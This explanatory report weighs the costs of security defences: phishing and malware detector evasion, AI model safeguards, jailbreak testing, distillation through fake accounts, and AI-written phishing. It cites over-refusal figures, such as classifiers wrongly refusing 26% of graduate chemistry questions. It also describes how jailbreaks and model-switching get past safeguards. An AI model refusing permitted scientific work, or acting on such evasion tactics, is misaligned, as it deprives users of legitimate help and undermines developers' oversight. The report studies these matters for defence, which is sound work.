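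## Malware and phishing detectors under test

Banks see a fraud only when the money is about to move. Security companies try to stop it earlier by detecting phishing pages and malicious programs (malware). Researchers have tested these detectors closely enough to estimate what one more hour of a defender's work achieves.

### Blurred logos and missing names

Academic work on fooling classifiers mostly studies small changes that an algorithm computes, but real phishers seem to use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues picked 100 evasive-looking pages out of a commercial detector's log, and each imitated one of the 40 brands that phishers targeted most. The most common tricks are listed below, and some pages used several.

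| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

The phishing detector partly relies on reading the brand name and logo in a screenshot of the page. Blurring can stop software from reading them while a hurried person still recognises the brand. A criminal can blur them in minutes with an image editor and reuse the result on every copy of the page, as phishers have done for decades. At five minutes per page, analysts would need about 765 hours to review the month's 9,174 uncertain pages, which is nearly five full-time jobs. Only about 2% of that work would concern deliberate evasion.

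The log can't show how the most successful phishers work, because pages that the detector confidently rated as safe never reached an analyst and so never entered the sample. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye and could have missed computed changes too small to see. They acknowledge that only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. Still, a phisher who succeeds with a blurred logo has little reason to spend more on a cleverer method, as the economic models predicted.

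### What a query costs

The organisers of the 2021 phishing contest ranked teams by how many detectors they fooled and then by how few queries they used. Each query returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a page had to score below 0.1 to count as an evasion. Four teams had perfect scores.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two people |
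| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not known |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Not known |

If everyone had worked from the first day, the winners would have spent 84 person-days and the third-placed entrant would have spent 12. But the winners may have done little work before day 31.

The public leaderboard also affected the counts. After day 12, everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors to practise on, which might have taken thousands of queries but probably less human effort. They dropped the idea after seeing a rival's score of 343. The contest shows how few queries a skilled team can manage with when the prize depends on it, but a criminal would rather save money and time.

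An example with invented hours shows when the number of queries changes which method is cheaper. Suppose the third-placed entrant worked 40 hours, the fourth-placed team spent five hours on a script, and skilled work costs $50 an hour. Labour then cost the entrant $2,000 and the team $250. The script used 9,374 more queries, so it was cheaper overall if each query cost less than about 19 cents.

Defenders can raise that price. To test a page against the commercial detector in the phishing log, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist. Layered systems such as Facebook's also hide which check caught the attacker. Either obstacle makes automated guessing more expensive, which gives the attacker more reason to hire an expert.

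### Hiding a malicious program

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 contest that tested both defenders and attackers. Teams first submitted malware detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Other teams then altered 50 malicious Windows programs without breaking them. The best detector stopped 77% of the altered files. It combined signatures of known malware, a classifier and a check for people probing it with repeated queries.

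The winning attackers got all 50 files past every detector, including that one, by placing the malware inside another program. The 77% is an average over contestants of mixed skill, so it overstates the protection a company would have once criminals could copy or buy the winners' method.

In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank spent $1,500 training a small language model whose malware evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint in about 8% of cases, according to ITC.ua. The project took him about three months, according to Windows Central. If his time is valued at $10,000 a month, it cost 20 times as much as the training. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, likewise considers engineering the tool the expensive part.

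A criminal who spent the same $31,500 and sold access to infected American computers at the 2010 price of 12.5 cents each would need about 250,000 computers to break even. One who extorts large companies might break even with a single victim, but at an 8% success rate he would need about a dozen tries for each success, and any failure may alert the company.

### Keeping a malware classifier up to date

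Defenders spend mainly to keep up with change. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 99 to 76 out of 100 within six months. Without updates, a classifier missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years.

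The usual remedy is active learning. Each month a selection rule picks the apps with the least certain scores, and analysts label them for retraining. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.86% of harmless apps. Chen and colleagues cut these rates to 9% and 0.48% with a better selection rule and a training method that places related malware close together. Their rule worked better partly because it sent analysts examples of the malware family causing the most misses, which the older rule had passed over.

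That result did not hold up over a longer period. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, tested the 2023 method on a million apps from 2013 to 2025. With 400 labels a month, it scored only 43 because it flagged about 90% of harmless apps. Their own method, which also learns from unlabelled apps, did much better.

| Labels per month | F1, apps from 2012–2018 | F1, apps from 2013–2025 | Malware missed, 2013–2025 |
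|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first year | 67.2 | 30.9 | 75% |
| 50 | 90.1 | 70.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 91.9 | 73.8 | 30% |
| 200 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 27% |
| 400 | 93.5 | 77.7 | 24% |

On the longer collection, the first 50 labels a month raised the score by 40 points, and the next 350 added about 7. The choice of apps to label mattered more than the number. When Haque and colleagues chose 400 apps a month at random, the score was 36, about half the score with 50 well-chosen apps.

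These budgets are small. Haque and colleagues put an analyst's limit at 80 files a day, so 400 labels take one person a week. That limit may be an assumption, since *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) used the same number as a hypothetical daily budget. The monthly figures also leave out the first year's labels. Haque and colleagues started the longer test with labels for 40% of the 2013 apps, or about 35,000, roughly seven years' worth at 400 a month. A company would probably get most of those from antivirus scans, which are cheaper and less reliable than analysts. *SEED* (2026) found that an older method lost accuracy on two collections when only part of its data had labels.

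Computing time is a minor expense by comparison. Haque and colleagues' method took 96 seconds for one pass of initial training and one of retraining on 100,000 apps, while the 2023 method took 39 minutes.

### Is labelling a fixed or a marginal cost?

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, set budgets as a share of new files instead of a fixed number. They tested Windows classifiers on 1.5 million files from collections released for 2017 and 2018, about half of them malicious. The first two columns below show their results for one selection rule, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. The other two are based on the assumption that the files arrived evenly over 24 months.

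| Share of new files labelled | Malware caught | Labels per month | Extra malicious files caught per extra label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0 | |
| 1% | 69.0% | 625 | 6.2 |
| 2% | 73.5% | 1,250 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 79.6% | 3,125 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 84.8% | 6,250 | 0.5 |
| All | 86.7% | 62,500 | 0.01 |

If an analyst labels 80 files in an eight-hour day and costs $50 an hour, each label costs $5. Raising the share of files labelled from 5% to 10% then costs about $10 for each extra malicious file caught, and raising it from 10% to 100% costs about $470 for each. Anderson and colleagues' estimates imply that cleaning one infected computer costs about $100. At that rate, the increase to 10% pays for itself if one in ten of the extra malicious files would have infected a computer. Labelling every file pays for itself only if each extra malicious file would have infected about five computers.

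It is less clear how the cost of labeling grows with the number of files. Haque and colleagues' longer collection averages about 7,000 apps a month, so 400 labels a month covered nearly 6% of them. They put the number of new malicious Android files at more than 300,000 a month. If a defender has to label 6% of those, the work takes about 10 analysts. If 400 well-chosen labels are enough at any volume, it takes one analyst one week a month.

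The defender's labelling costs probably depend on how many kinds of malware appear, because criminals make many files from one design and labelling a few of them helps the classifier recognise the rest. The malware in the 2013–2025 collection belongs to 1,380 families, with an average of 268 files each. If so, making ten times as many copies would add little to the defender's labelling costs, while building a tool for making varied malware would add a lot.

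To avoid labelling by hand, defenders have let the classifier label new files itself when its score is clear. In Minnei and colleagues' Windows test, this method made detection worse when used on its own. A classifier that labelled 10% of new files itself caught about 52% of malware, compared with 57% for one that was never retrained, because it kept training on its own mistakes. The method did help when analysts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files. *ADAPT* (2025) also found that self-labelling can delay the decline in performance, but that human labels may eventually become necessary.

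All these accuracy figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the experiments treat the analysts' labels as correct and immediate. Miller and colleagues tested both assumptions on 1.1 million files submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. Their classifier caught 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80, while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless files. When the simulated reviewers missed a tenth of the malware and misjudged 5% of harmless files, detection with 80 reviews fell from 89% to 82%. Timing had a larger effect, since training on labels that antivirus companies settled on months later, which a real defender would not yet have, raised detection without reviewers from 72% to 91%.

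If active learning selects only files with uncertain scores, analysts never see malware that the classifier confidently rates as harmless, just as they never saw the most convincing phishing pages. Haque and colleagues partly address this by also selecting files that look unlike any labeled file.

### False alarms

As with payment fraud, most alarms are false when malware is rare, and an average F1 score doesn't show this. For 2025, the longer Android collection contains 44,640 harmless apps and only 23 malicious ones. At the method's average error rates, it would catch about 17 of the 23 and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless apps, or roughly 60 false alarms for each malicious app caught. The true share of malware may be higher, because antivirus companies can take weeks to agree on new files.

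Companies that run detectors on their own networks face worse odds. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Even at one minute per alert, reading 24,000 alerts would take 50 analysts a full working day, so no team of ordinary size can read them all. Another study the paper cites found that analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false positives. Prinos and Brush work for a company that sells automated security tests and gains if customers doubt their detectors, but the figures come from other researchers.

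False alarms also slow defenders down. Microsoft advises customers to run each new blocking policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, monitor it for 30 days, and add exceptions for their own software before turning on blocking. An attacker who finds a gap in these settings may therefore have a month to use it after the customer notices. The advice covers settings that each customer controls, not the malware signatures that a supplier sends to everyone.

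### One rule for every customer

Those signatures are the best argument that defenders have a cost advantage. When a security product finds a suspicious file on one customer's computer, it can send the file to the supplier. An analyst there writes a rule, and the supplier distributes it to every customer at almost no extra cost. The attacker then has to build a new disguise. Berlin was willing to bet that if an attacker used most of the published evasion methods on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force him to rewrite his tool.

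Suppose a disguise costs $1,000, reaches 500 computers a day and earns $1 from each. The attacker needs two days to break even, and a supplier who responds in six hours limits his earnings to $125. But if he attacks one company a week and earns $50,000 from each success, the supplier may not receive a copy until after he has been paid. Sharing samples therefore works best against attackers who depend on volume. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that Berlin had large-scale attacks in mind when he made his bet, while academic papers often assume a careful attacker who would be harder to notice.

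Antivirus suppliers often take longer than a few hours to detect malware. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. These figures are more than a decade old, but at that time attackers had at least a week to earn back the cost of more than a quarter of their malware.

The other half of the argument is that an attacker has to work out each evasion again in every new environment. The contests are some evidence against this, because the winners' disguises worked on all the detectors at once. However, those detectors mostly judged a file or page by its contents, without watching what it did on a real network. Prinos and Brush tested a Microsoft product that does watch. In their test network, alerts from earlier practice attacks accumulated until the product began isolating machines and stopping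 the attacking software, and several runs in a row produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear the old alerts before each new run, which a criminal inside a victim's network usually cannot do.

### Malware that adapts against a detector that kills it

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, tried to measure both halves of the argument by letting malware and a detector adapt to each other on isolated virtual machines. The malware had adjustable traits, such as the timing of its actions and where it stored its files. The detector, which had learned what normal activity looks like on these machines, searched for the malware every 90 seconds and shut down whatever it found. Luo then kept the variants that survived and changed them one trait at a time.

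A defence that used only a list of known threats raised no alerts in 12 tests, so the malware was under no pressure to change. None of the nine variants survived once the learned detector was used. In the fourth generation, after Luo had made two more traits adjustable, one variant survived all three runs, finished its tasks and escaped detection in six searches.

Luo nevertheless concludes that the defender has the cost advantage. The detector could train on 884,000 recorded events as often as necessary, while each malware variant got one result, survival or death, from a ten-minute round. Luo estimates that the defender learns 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. That ratio compares unlike things, because the defender can't learn from a record of normal activity what the next attack will look like, while the attacker can learn from a single survival that a method works.

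The attacker's disadvantage also disappears if he can practise in private. The operators of the Cutwail botnet tested drafts against their own copy of a spam filter, and Luo's malware trained on cloned machines that ran the genuine rules of Falco, an open-source detector. It then completed its tasks undetected by Falco, Microsoft's product and two others running together. For that test, Luo switched off the function that sends suspicious files to Microsoft, so the malware never faced shared detection. Luo asserts that one rule protects millions of computers but did not measure this.

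Luo's results also suggest that the detectors that are easiest to share are the easiest to evade. A simple rule works on every computer, but Luo notes that an attacker can often get around one by renaming a program. A detector that learns normal activity is much harder to evade, because the attacker has to imitate that activity, but normal activity differs from one computer to the next. A detector trained on web servers wrongly flagged 19% of normal events on software developers' machines and 14% on desktops. On public data from a larger network, false alarms rose from zero on the day of training to between 5% and 24% a week later. The defender therefore has to fit this kind of detector to each type of machine and keep retraining it.

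Detection rates vary just as widely. In Luo's headline result, the detector caught 93% of the malware's activity and wrongly flagged 3.84% of normal events, but in a later test the full detector wrongly flagged 24.7% of them. On the public data, which record human testers attacking a real network, detection ranged from 23% to 87% and was lowest where the testers behaved most like ordinary users. The study covers one laboratory and one family of malware. Its log lists only 77 experiments, which were enough for the malware to produce a variant that the detector missed.

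## Safeguards on AI models: what they cost to run and to defeat

AI developers, like antivirus companies, have to find a few malicious inputs among very many harmless ones. Some people try to get an AI model to help them make a weapon or break into a network, and others want to copy the model itself. Developers use several kinds of safeguard, which cost money in different ways.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main cost |
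|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Fixed, for each new model |
| Filters | Classifiers check requests and answers | Computing for every exchange |
| Account checks and bans | Users prove who they are, and the developer closes accounts that break its rules | A few cents to several dollars per account, partly paid by honest users |
| Investigators | Staff trace suspicious activity to the people behind it | Wages for each case |

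Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published what its filters cost to run. Figures for the other safeguards are much scarcer.

### From 24% extra computing to 1%

In 2025 Anthropic introduced filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained them on labelled examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. In tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But they also increased computing by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

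*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced both costs. The company first made the filter stronger but more expensive by replacing separate checks on the request and the answer with one classifier that reads them together. It then added a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive to run, that reads everything first and passes on only the most suspicious 10% or so. The current version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer, so screening most traffic costs almost nothing.

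| Anthropic's filters | Extra computing | Traffic refused | Serious defeats per 100,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38% | 1.9 |
| One large classifier for both | about 36% | | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | about 7% | | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together (2026) | about 1% | 0.05% | 0.5 |

The 36% and 7% are rough conversions of the cost ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. The 1% applies to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same filter would probably take a bigger share of the computing on a small model.

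The two refusal rates also come from very different amounts of data. Anthropic measured the 0.38% rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of traffic and seems to include every exchange the filter flagged. Some of those may have been real attempts at misuse, in which case the rate of wrongful refusals would be below 0.05%.

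These refusals may cost users more than the filters cost Anthropic. Suppose a million requests use $10,000 of computing, and each wrongful refusal wastes two minutes of a user's time, valued at $25 an hour. The 2025 filters would cost Anthropic $2,370 and users about $3,170. The 2026 filters would cost Anthropic about $100 and users about $420.

OpenAI saves computing in a similar way. According to *Exstill* (2026), it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which exchanges a slower reasoning model should examine. OpenAI also checks for misbehaviour by its Astra model whenever the model uses tools, and says this takes a significant amount of computing.

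### Refusals fall mostly on scientists

An average of 0.05% can include a much higher rate for a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the 2025 filters, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of graduate-level ones. A chemist who asked 20 graduate-level questions a day would have had about five refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so a developer can prevent some of these refusals by paying for more computing.

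The rate also varies between models from the same developer. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. Its small lead on toxins could be due to chance, so the extra refusals may have added no protection.

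Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that classifiers alone can't solve this problem. Researchers used Claude to redesign toxins for purposes they described as medical, but the same work could produce poisons. A filter that reads only the conversation can't tell which the researcher intends. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Verification requires some paperwork from honest scientists, but that may be worthwhile for a chemist who would otherwise lose a quarter of her answers.

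### One answer or reliable access

A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. At a success rate of 4.4%, an attacker needs about 23 attempts on average to get one answer, compared with one or two at 86%. Needing 23 attempts is a weak barrier if attempts cost almost nothing. It is a stronger one if failed attempts lead to a ban, or if the attacker needs a long series of correct answers and can't easily tell which are correct.

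Researchers therefore focus mostly on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find one method that would answer eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and a method counted as "high-risk" if it worked on more than five questions. Testers found 13 high-risk methods against the 2025 filters, but only four answered all eight questions, so the filters look about three times as strong under the stricter definition.

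Jailbreaks that get past the filters can also make the model less useful. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one kind of jailbreak and 32% under another, so an attacker has less reason to trust its answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

Testers found only one high-risk method in 198,000 attempts against the current filters. If those filters were only as strong as the version that used a small classifier followed by a large one, testers would have found one or none about half the time. If they were only as strong as the 2025 filters, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The tests are therefore good evidence that Anthropic cut its costs without weakening the filters, and weaker evidence that it made them stronger.

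### Hours and prizes

Anthropic offered prizes of up to $15,000 to people who could defeat a prototype of the 2025 filters. According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype refused too much and needed a lot of computing. A separate bounty programme for the first-generation filters produced one universal jailbreak.

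A single $15,000 prize divided by 3,000 hours is $5 an hour, so most of the testers probably took part out of curiosity or for their reputations. Bounties show what such people can do in their spare time, but a criminal or government that pays professionals might do better. Experts outside Anthropic's later programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although testers inside it had found none. The experts needed automated tools and substantial effort.

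The average time testers take to defeat a safeguard can mislead because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The four testers who fully defeated the 2025 filters reported spending an average of 27 hours each, and the one who defeated the single large classifier reported 100 hours. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the current filters without finding a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that work would cost more than $170,000.

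The best independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. At $100 an hour, the cost of the expert's time rose from about $17 to more than $700. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, counting only those that give answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

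The time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours partly because the expert could use a publicly known method against the earlier system but had to invent one for the later system. Once somebody publishes the new method, the next attacker may need only minutes to defeat the system, until the developer blocks the method. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to invent one.

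Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, says it took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among recent systems from different developers, some fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took experts many hours. More capable models were hardly better protected, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

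Later attacks may also need less than seven hours of labour. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Automation lets attackers do much of the work once instead of repeating it for each attack, as one team did in the phishing contest. It also requires many attempts, which gives the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

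Published research on AI security covers successful attacks more than defences that hold. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in 16 reviews of the field. A researcher can publish an attack after breaking one model once, but has to show that a proposed defence withstands many kinds of attack.

### Copying a model through fake accounts

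Some attackers want a model's ordinary answers so they can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month, according to Lawfare, and Google's example involved 100,000 queries.

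By September, Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave these figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
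| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Nobody outside these companies knows what either side spent, but an example with invented prices suggests which costs matter. Suppose Alibaba needed 10,000 accounts at $5 each, including a verification code, an internet address and a virtual payment card, and paid one cent per exchange. The accounts would have cost $50,000 and the exchanges $1.5 million, so doubling the price of an account would raise the total by about 3%. Bans would double the total only if they closed each account within about 500 exchanges, or roughly 14 hours at the campaign's peak rate.

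Bans have been easy to get around. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude to virologists in countries where the company does not operate. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

Some of the attackers' costs fall on other people. Resellers use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (the codes that let a company's software use Claude), and the owners may have to pay the bill. Where the payment was genuine, Anthropic earned money from the exchanges, and its main loss was that a competitor's model improved.

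Measures that make each exchange less useful to attackers may therefore work better than bans alone. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic also tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can close them together, and it asks some users to verify their identity. It has not published how many honest users fail that check.

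Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns to support American restrictions on chip exports. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much each rival model improved. But US agencies support the general accusation. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

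### Attackers choose the weakest adequate model

An attacker can avoid the best safeguards by using another model that is good enough. Zhipu wanted training material on hacking from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When the safeguards interfered, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. The reseller that served virologists automatically sent a more permissive competitor the questions that Claude would refuse.

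Moving an attacker to a weaker model can still reduce harm. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judged that these older models provided mostly clerical help. But this protection lasts only until a model with weaker or no safeguards can do the same work.

### When the user holds the weights

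Open-weight models change the costs most. Their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable computers can run them. The developer pays for refusal training once, and users can cheaply remove it. Users can also turn off any filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times as easy to defeat as closed ones.

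A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards gains less. Moonshot AI did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 points instead of 57.5. Much of that gain probably comes from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which a developer can't leave out without making the model worse for everyone. The AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that removing data can prevent harmful capabilities, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

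The value of safeguards on closed models therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind. Estimates differ because they measure different things.

| Source | Open models' lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Hacking ability |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking ability |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking ability |
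| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | about 3 months | General benchmark scores |

The AI Security Institute based its 2026 figure on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI, a research group, published its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models. If Kimi lags further behind in hacking than in general ability, one reason may be that Moonshot removed cyberattack material.

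An attacker who needs a new capability right away has to pay for a jailbreak, while one who can wait about six months may need only the computers to run an open model. The AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to repair software or prepare for new threats. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may shorten the delay. Anthropic says Moonshot trained its models partly on Claude's answers, so accounts that Anthropic fails to close can help produce open models that later make its filters easier to avoid.

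## AI-assisted attacks: experiments and field reports

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards, or runs an open-weight model without any, still needs the attack to earn more than it costs. Phishing is the best-studied example. Spear phishing, which tailors each message to its recipient, fools a far larger share of recipients than bulk email does, but someone has to research every target. Florêncio and Herley argued that such costs protect most people from attack. AI may remove that protection if it can do the research and writing for a few cents.

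### AI against a human expert

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 people, recruited mostly around universities. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would send them phishing messages and track their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. For two of the groups, a program searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it.

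| Group | Message | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human expert | One message for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A different message for each person | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, with corrections where needed | 56% |

The groups were too small to show that the AI emails and the expert's emails worked equally well. The AI emails could be up to about 28 percentage points better or worse than the expert's. But both did far better than the control message.

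The clearer difference was in cost. When the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four recipients, each email took about 34 minutes, mostly for research. The AI did the same work for about four cents per email. To estimate profits, the researchers assumed that a victim loses $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing. An email that 54% of recipients click then earns $1.73 on average. The table assumes that tailored emails written by hand would do equally well, and adds one cent per email for replacement internet domains.

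| How the attacker produces a tailored email | Cost | Result per email |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, at the average American wage | $19.37 | −$17.64 |
| By hand, at the average Russian wage | $3.08 | −$1.35 |
| With AI | $0.05 | +$1.68 |

The tool also has a fixed cost, which the researchers estimated at $16,120 for 260 hours of programming. Allowing for a minute of cheap labour per email, they calculated that an attacker would recover this after about 10,000 emails, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a theft.

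The researchers' profit figures exaggerate the AI's lead over the expert because they count 30 minutes of his time for every recipient, although he wrote one message for all 25. Spread over the group, that is 1.2 minutes each. At American wages, he would then earn about $52 an hour more than an ordinary job would pay, compared with $66 for the AI. His message offered research posts to students and academics. The researchers doubted that one message would suit a larger, more varied group, so AI saves an attacker the most when the targets have little in common.

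### Other trials of AI-written scams

Click rates were much lower in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which compared human and AI emails inside a large organisation. The AI email did significantly better than the human one on one of three topics, and the results for the other two were mixed. On one of those two, about 5% of recipients clicked the link in the AI email. At the same payoff per click, that email would earn about 15 cents, which is three times what an AI email costs but much less than half an hour's work costs anywhere.

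In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from American seniors' groups. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, and 4.5% of the emails succeeded. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, and the volunteers knew it was about emails, which may have made them more careful.

More recent studies mostly ask people for their opinions, because sending real attacks raises ethical problems. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written messages or real phishing emails seemed. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages. The most personalised messages scored only 7.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of convincingness than the least personalised. What people say they would click may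 differ from what they do click, so the 2024 trials remain better evidence of what an attack would earn.

AI may save more labour in scams that need weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a relationship with the victim before proposing an investment. Gangs often use trafficked workers, who each handle dozens of conversations at once. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, a human operator and an AI they believed was human. When the partners asked for a favour at the end, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. That is about ten people compared with four, so the size of the AI's lead is uncertain, but an AI could replace human operators even if it only matched them.

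### Robbing smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone who finds a flaw in those rules may be able to take the money directly, without deceiving a victim or using a bank. Researchers can let an AI agent attack a private copy of the blockchain and measure how much it would have stolen.

Gervais and Zhou estimated in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) that scanning smart contracts becomes profitable for an attacker once a flaw is worth about $6,000, and for a defender once it is worth about $60,000. They assumed that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, so an attacker who breaks even at $6,000 spends about $6 per contract, including on contracts whose flaws his agent misses. A defender who scans other people's contracts has the same costs, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty, the reward for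 reporting a flaw, which is only about a tenth of the money at risk. If bounties paid half of that money, the defender would break even at $12,000.

The contract's owner is in a better position than a bounty hunter, because a $6 check with a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw is worth buying once the owner has more than $6,000 in the contract, the same threshold as the attacker's. The gap therefore matters mainly for contracts whose owners don't check them. The estimate also excludes some of a thief's costs, such as laundering the money and the risk of arrest. A thief who expects to keep half of what he takes needs a flaw worth $12,000 to break even.

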